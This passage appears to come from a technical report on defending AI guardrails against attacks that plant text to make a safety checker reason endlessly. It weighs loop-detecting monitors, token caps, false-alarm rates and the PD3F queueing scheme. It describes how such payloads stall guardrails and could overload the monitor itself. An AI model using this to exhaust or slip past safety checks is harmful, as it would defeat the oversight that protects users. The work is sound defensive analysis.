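| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | OverThink | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

On the first model, the monitor cut the average time under Deadlock from more than 428 seconds to less than 4. But a figure below 1 means the model stopped before writing as much as it normally would, so it had probably not reached an answer. A guardrail stopped at that point would have no verdict, so the outcome would still depend on the fallback policy, although the monitor would save time and tokens compared with a cap.

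False alarms would also interrupt legitimate checks. Wang and colleagues report false alarms on two of 193 correct mathematical solutions, or 1.04 percent. If the same rate applied to safety checks, a task with ten actions and three checks per action would have about a 27 percent chance of at least one false interruption. That rate comes from a monitor based on Gemini 3 Flash, whereas the attack results come from one based on GPT-4o, for which the paper gives no false-alarm rate. GPT-4o was less accurate at finding the step where a loop began, at 62 percent compared with 94 percent for Gemini.

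It is unclear whether the monitor would recognize schema-following. In 28 of Zhou and colleagues' 48 main results, the guardrail wrote at great length without the repetition that they count as a loop, and each passage looked like ordinary safety analysis. Without the list of errors in its instructions, Gemini 3 Flash correctly located the start of a loop in only 2 percent of cases, so a version for guardrails would probably need a description of planted forms. Nobody appears to have tested either version on a guardrail under this attack.

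The monitor's own computation also needs a limit. It reads all the earlier steps again each time, so for n steps of m tokens the total it reads is

m × n(n + 1)/2

An analysis of 50 steps with 80 tokens each has 4,000 tokens, but the monitor would read 102,000 because it rereads the analysis so far after each step, plus its own instructions every time. Reusing earlier computation would avoid much of this work. The monitor is also a language model that writes an answer about text the attacker has influenced, so a payload might make it write too much as well.

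Wang and colleagues describe a monitor that reached its output limit even though it was not itself attacked. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell into a loop that contained no blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as one step. The monitor detected the loop but began quoting it in full, and continued until it hit the limit. The defence increased the total time by 19 percent, from 41.92 to 50.06 seconds.

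The researchers suggest splitting the text by token count instead of at blank lines. A monitor that answered with a single token would also avoid the long quotation. The safeguard that takes the least compute is a cap, a program that counts tokens and stops the guardrail at a fixed number. A monitor is worth the additional compute only if it can stop most runaway checks well before a reasonable cap would.

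### Separate queues and limits per source

If a long check gets through, the operator can still keep it from delaying other users. PD3F, the framework in which Zhang and colleagues compared filters, does this for general LLM servers by giving each user a separate queue and a reputation score. After every response, it compares the request's running time, memory use, processor use and length with those of past harmless requests. Users with unusually demanding requests lose points, and the server handles requests from users with higher scores first.

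The score also determines how long a user's outputs may get before the server tries to end them:

soft limit = L_min + (S/S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

S is the user's current score, S₀ is a new user's score, L_max is the server's maximum output length, and L_min is twice the average length of a harmless output, or L_max if that is lower. If harmless outputs average 300 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user who has lost half the initial score gets a soft limit of 2,348 tokens. Beyond that point, the software raises the probability of the stop token, which increases h, the chance of stopping in the earlier formula. New users start with the full maximum, so the limit does little against an attacker's first request.

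In simulations with six models and three attacks, Zhang and colleagues report that PD3F served harmless requests at up to about five times the rate of a single queue that handles requests in order of arrival. When there was no attack, PD3F with Llama-70B served 40 percent fewer harmless requests per second than the single queue and took 67 percent longer to finish the work. Their claim that PD3F doesn't slow the server when there is no attack is broadly true of the other five models. They didn't test PD3F on guardrails.

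PD3F lowers the score of whoever sent the expensive request, which in this attack is the victim's agent. Other agents would wait less, but the victim would get slower service and shorter checks because of a document someone else wrote. To adapt the approach for a guardrail, an operator could instead record where the text in each check came from and limit the guardrail time that any one website, file or repository can use. Once a source reached its limit, actions that depended on it would go to a single-token check or wait for a person. An attacker could spread payloads over many sources, so the operator would also need an overall limit.

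The soft limit would also have to lead to a verdict, because making the stop token more likely in the middle of an analysis ends the output without a decision. Making the start of the verdict more likely would be better, for the same reason that a forced verdict is better than a plain cap.

Separate queues don't help while a long check occupies the only slot. PD3F chooses which users to serve before each round of responses, so it can't shorten a wait that has already begun except by ending the long output. Even with separate queues, the harmless workers in the LangGraph setup with four workers and one guardrail would have had to wait for the check in progress. The operator would have to reserve some capacity for each agent or limit the time of every check. If the limit were 30 seconds and each worker sent one check at a time, a harmless worker would wait at most 30 seconds for the slow check,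 plus the time for the other workers' normal checks.
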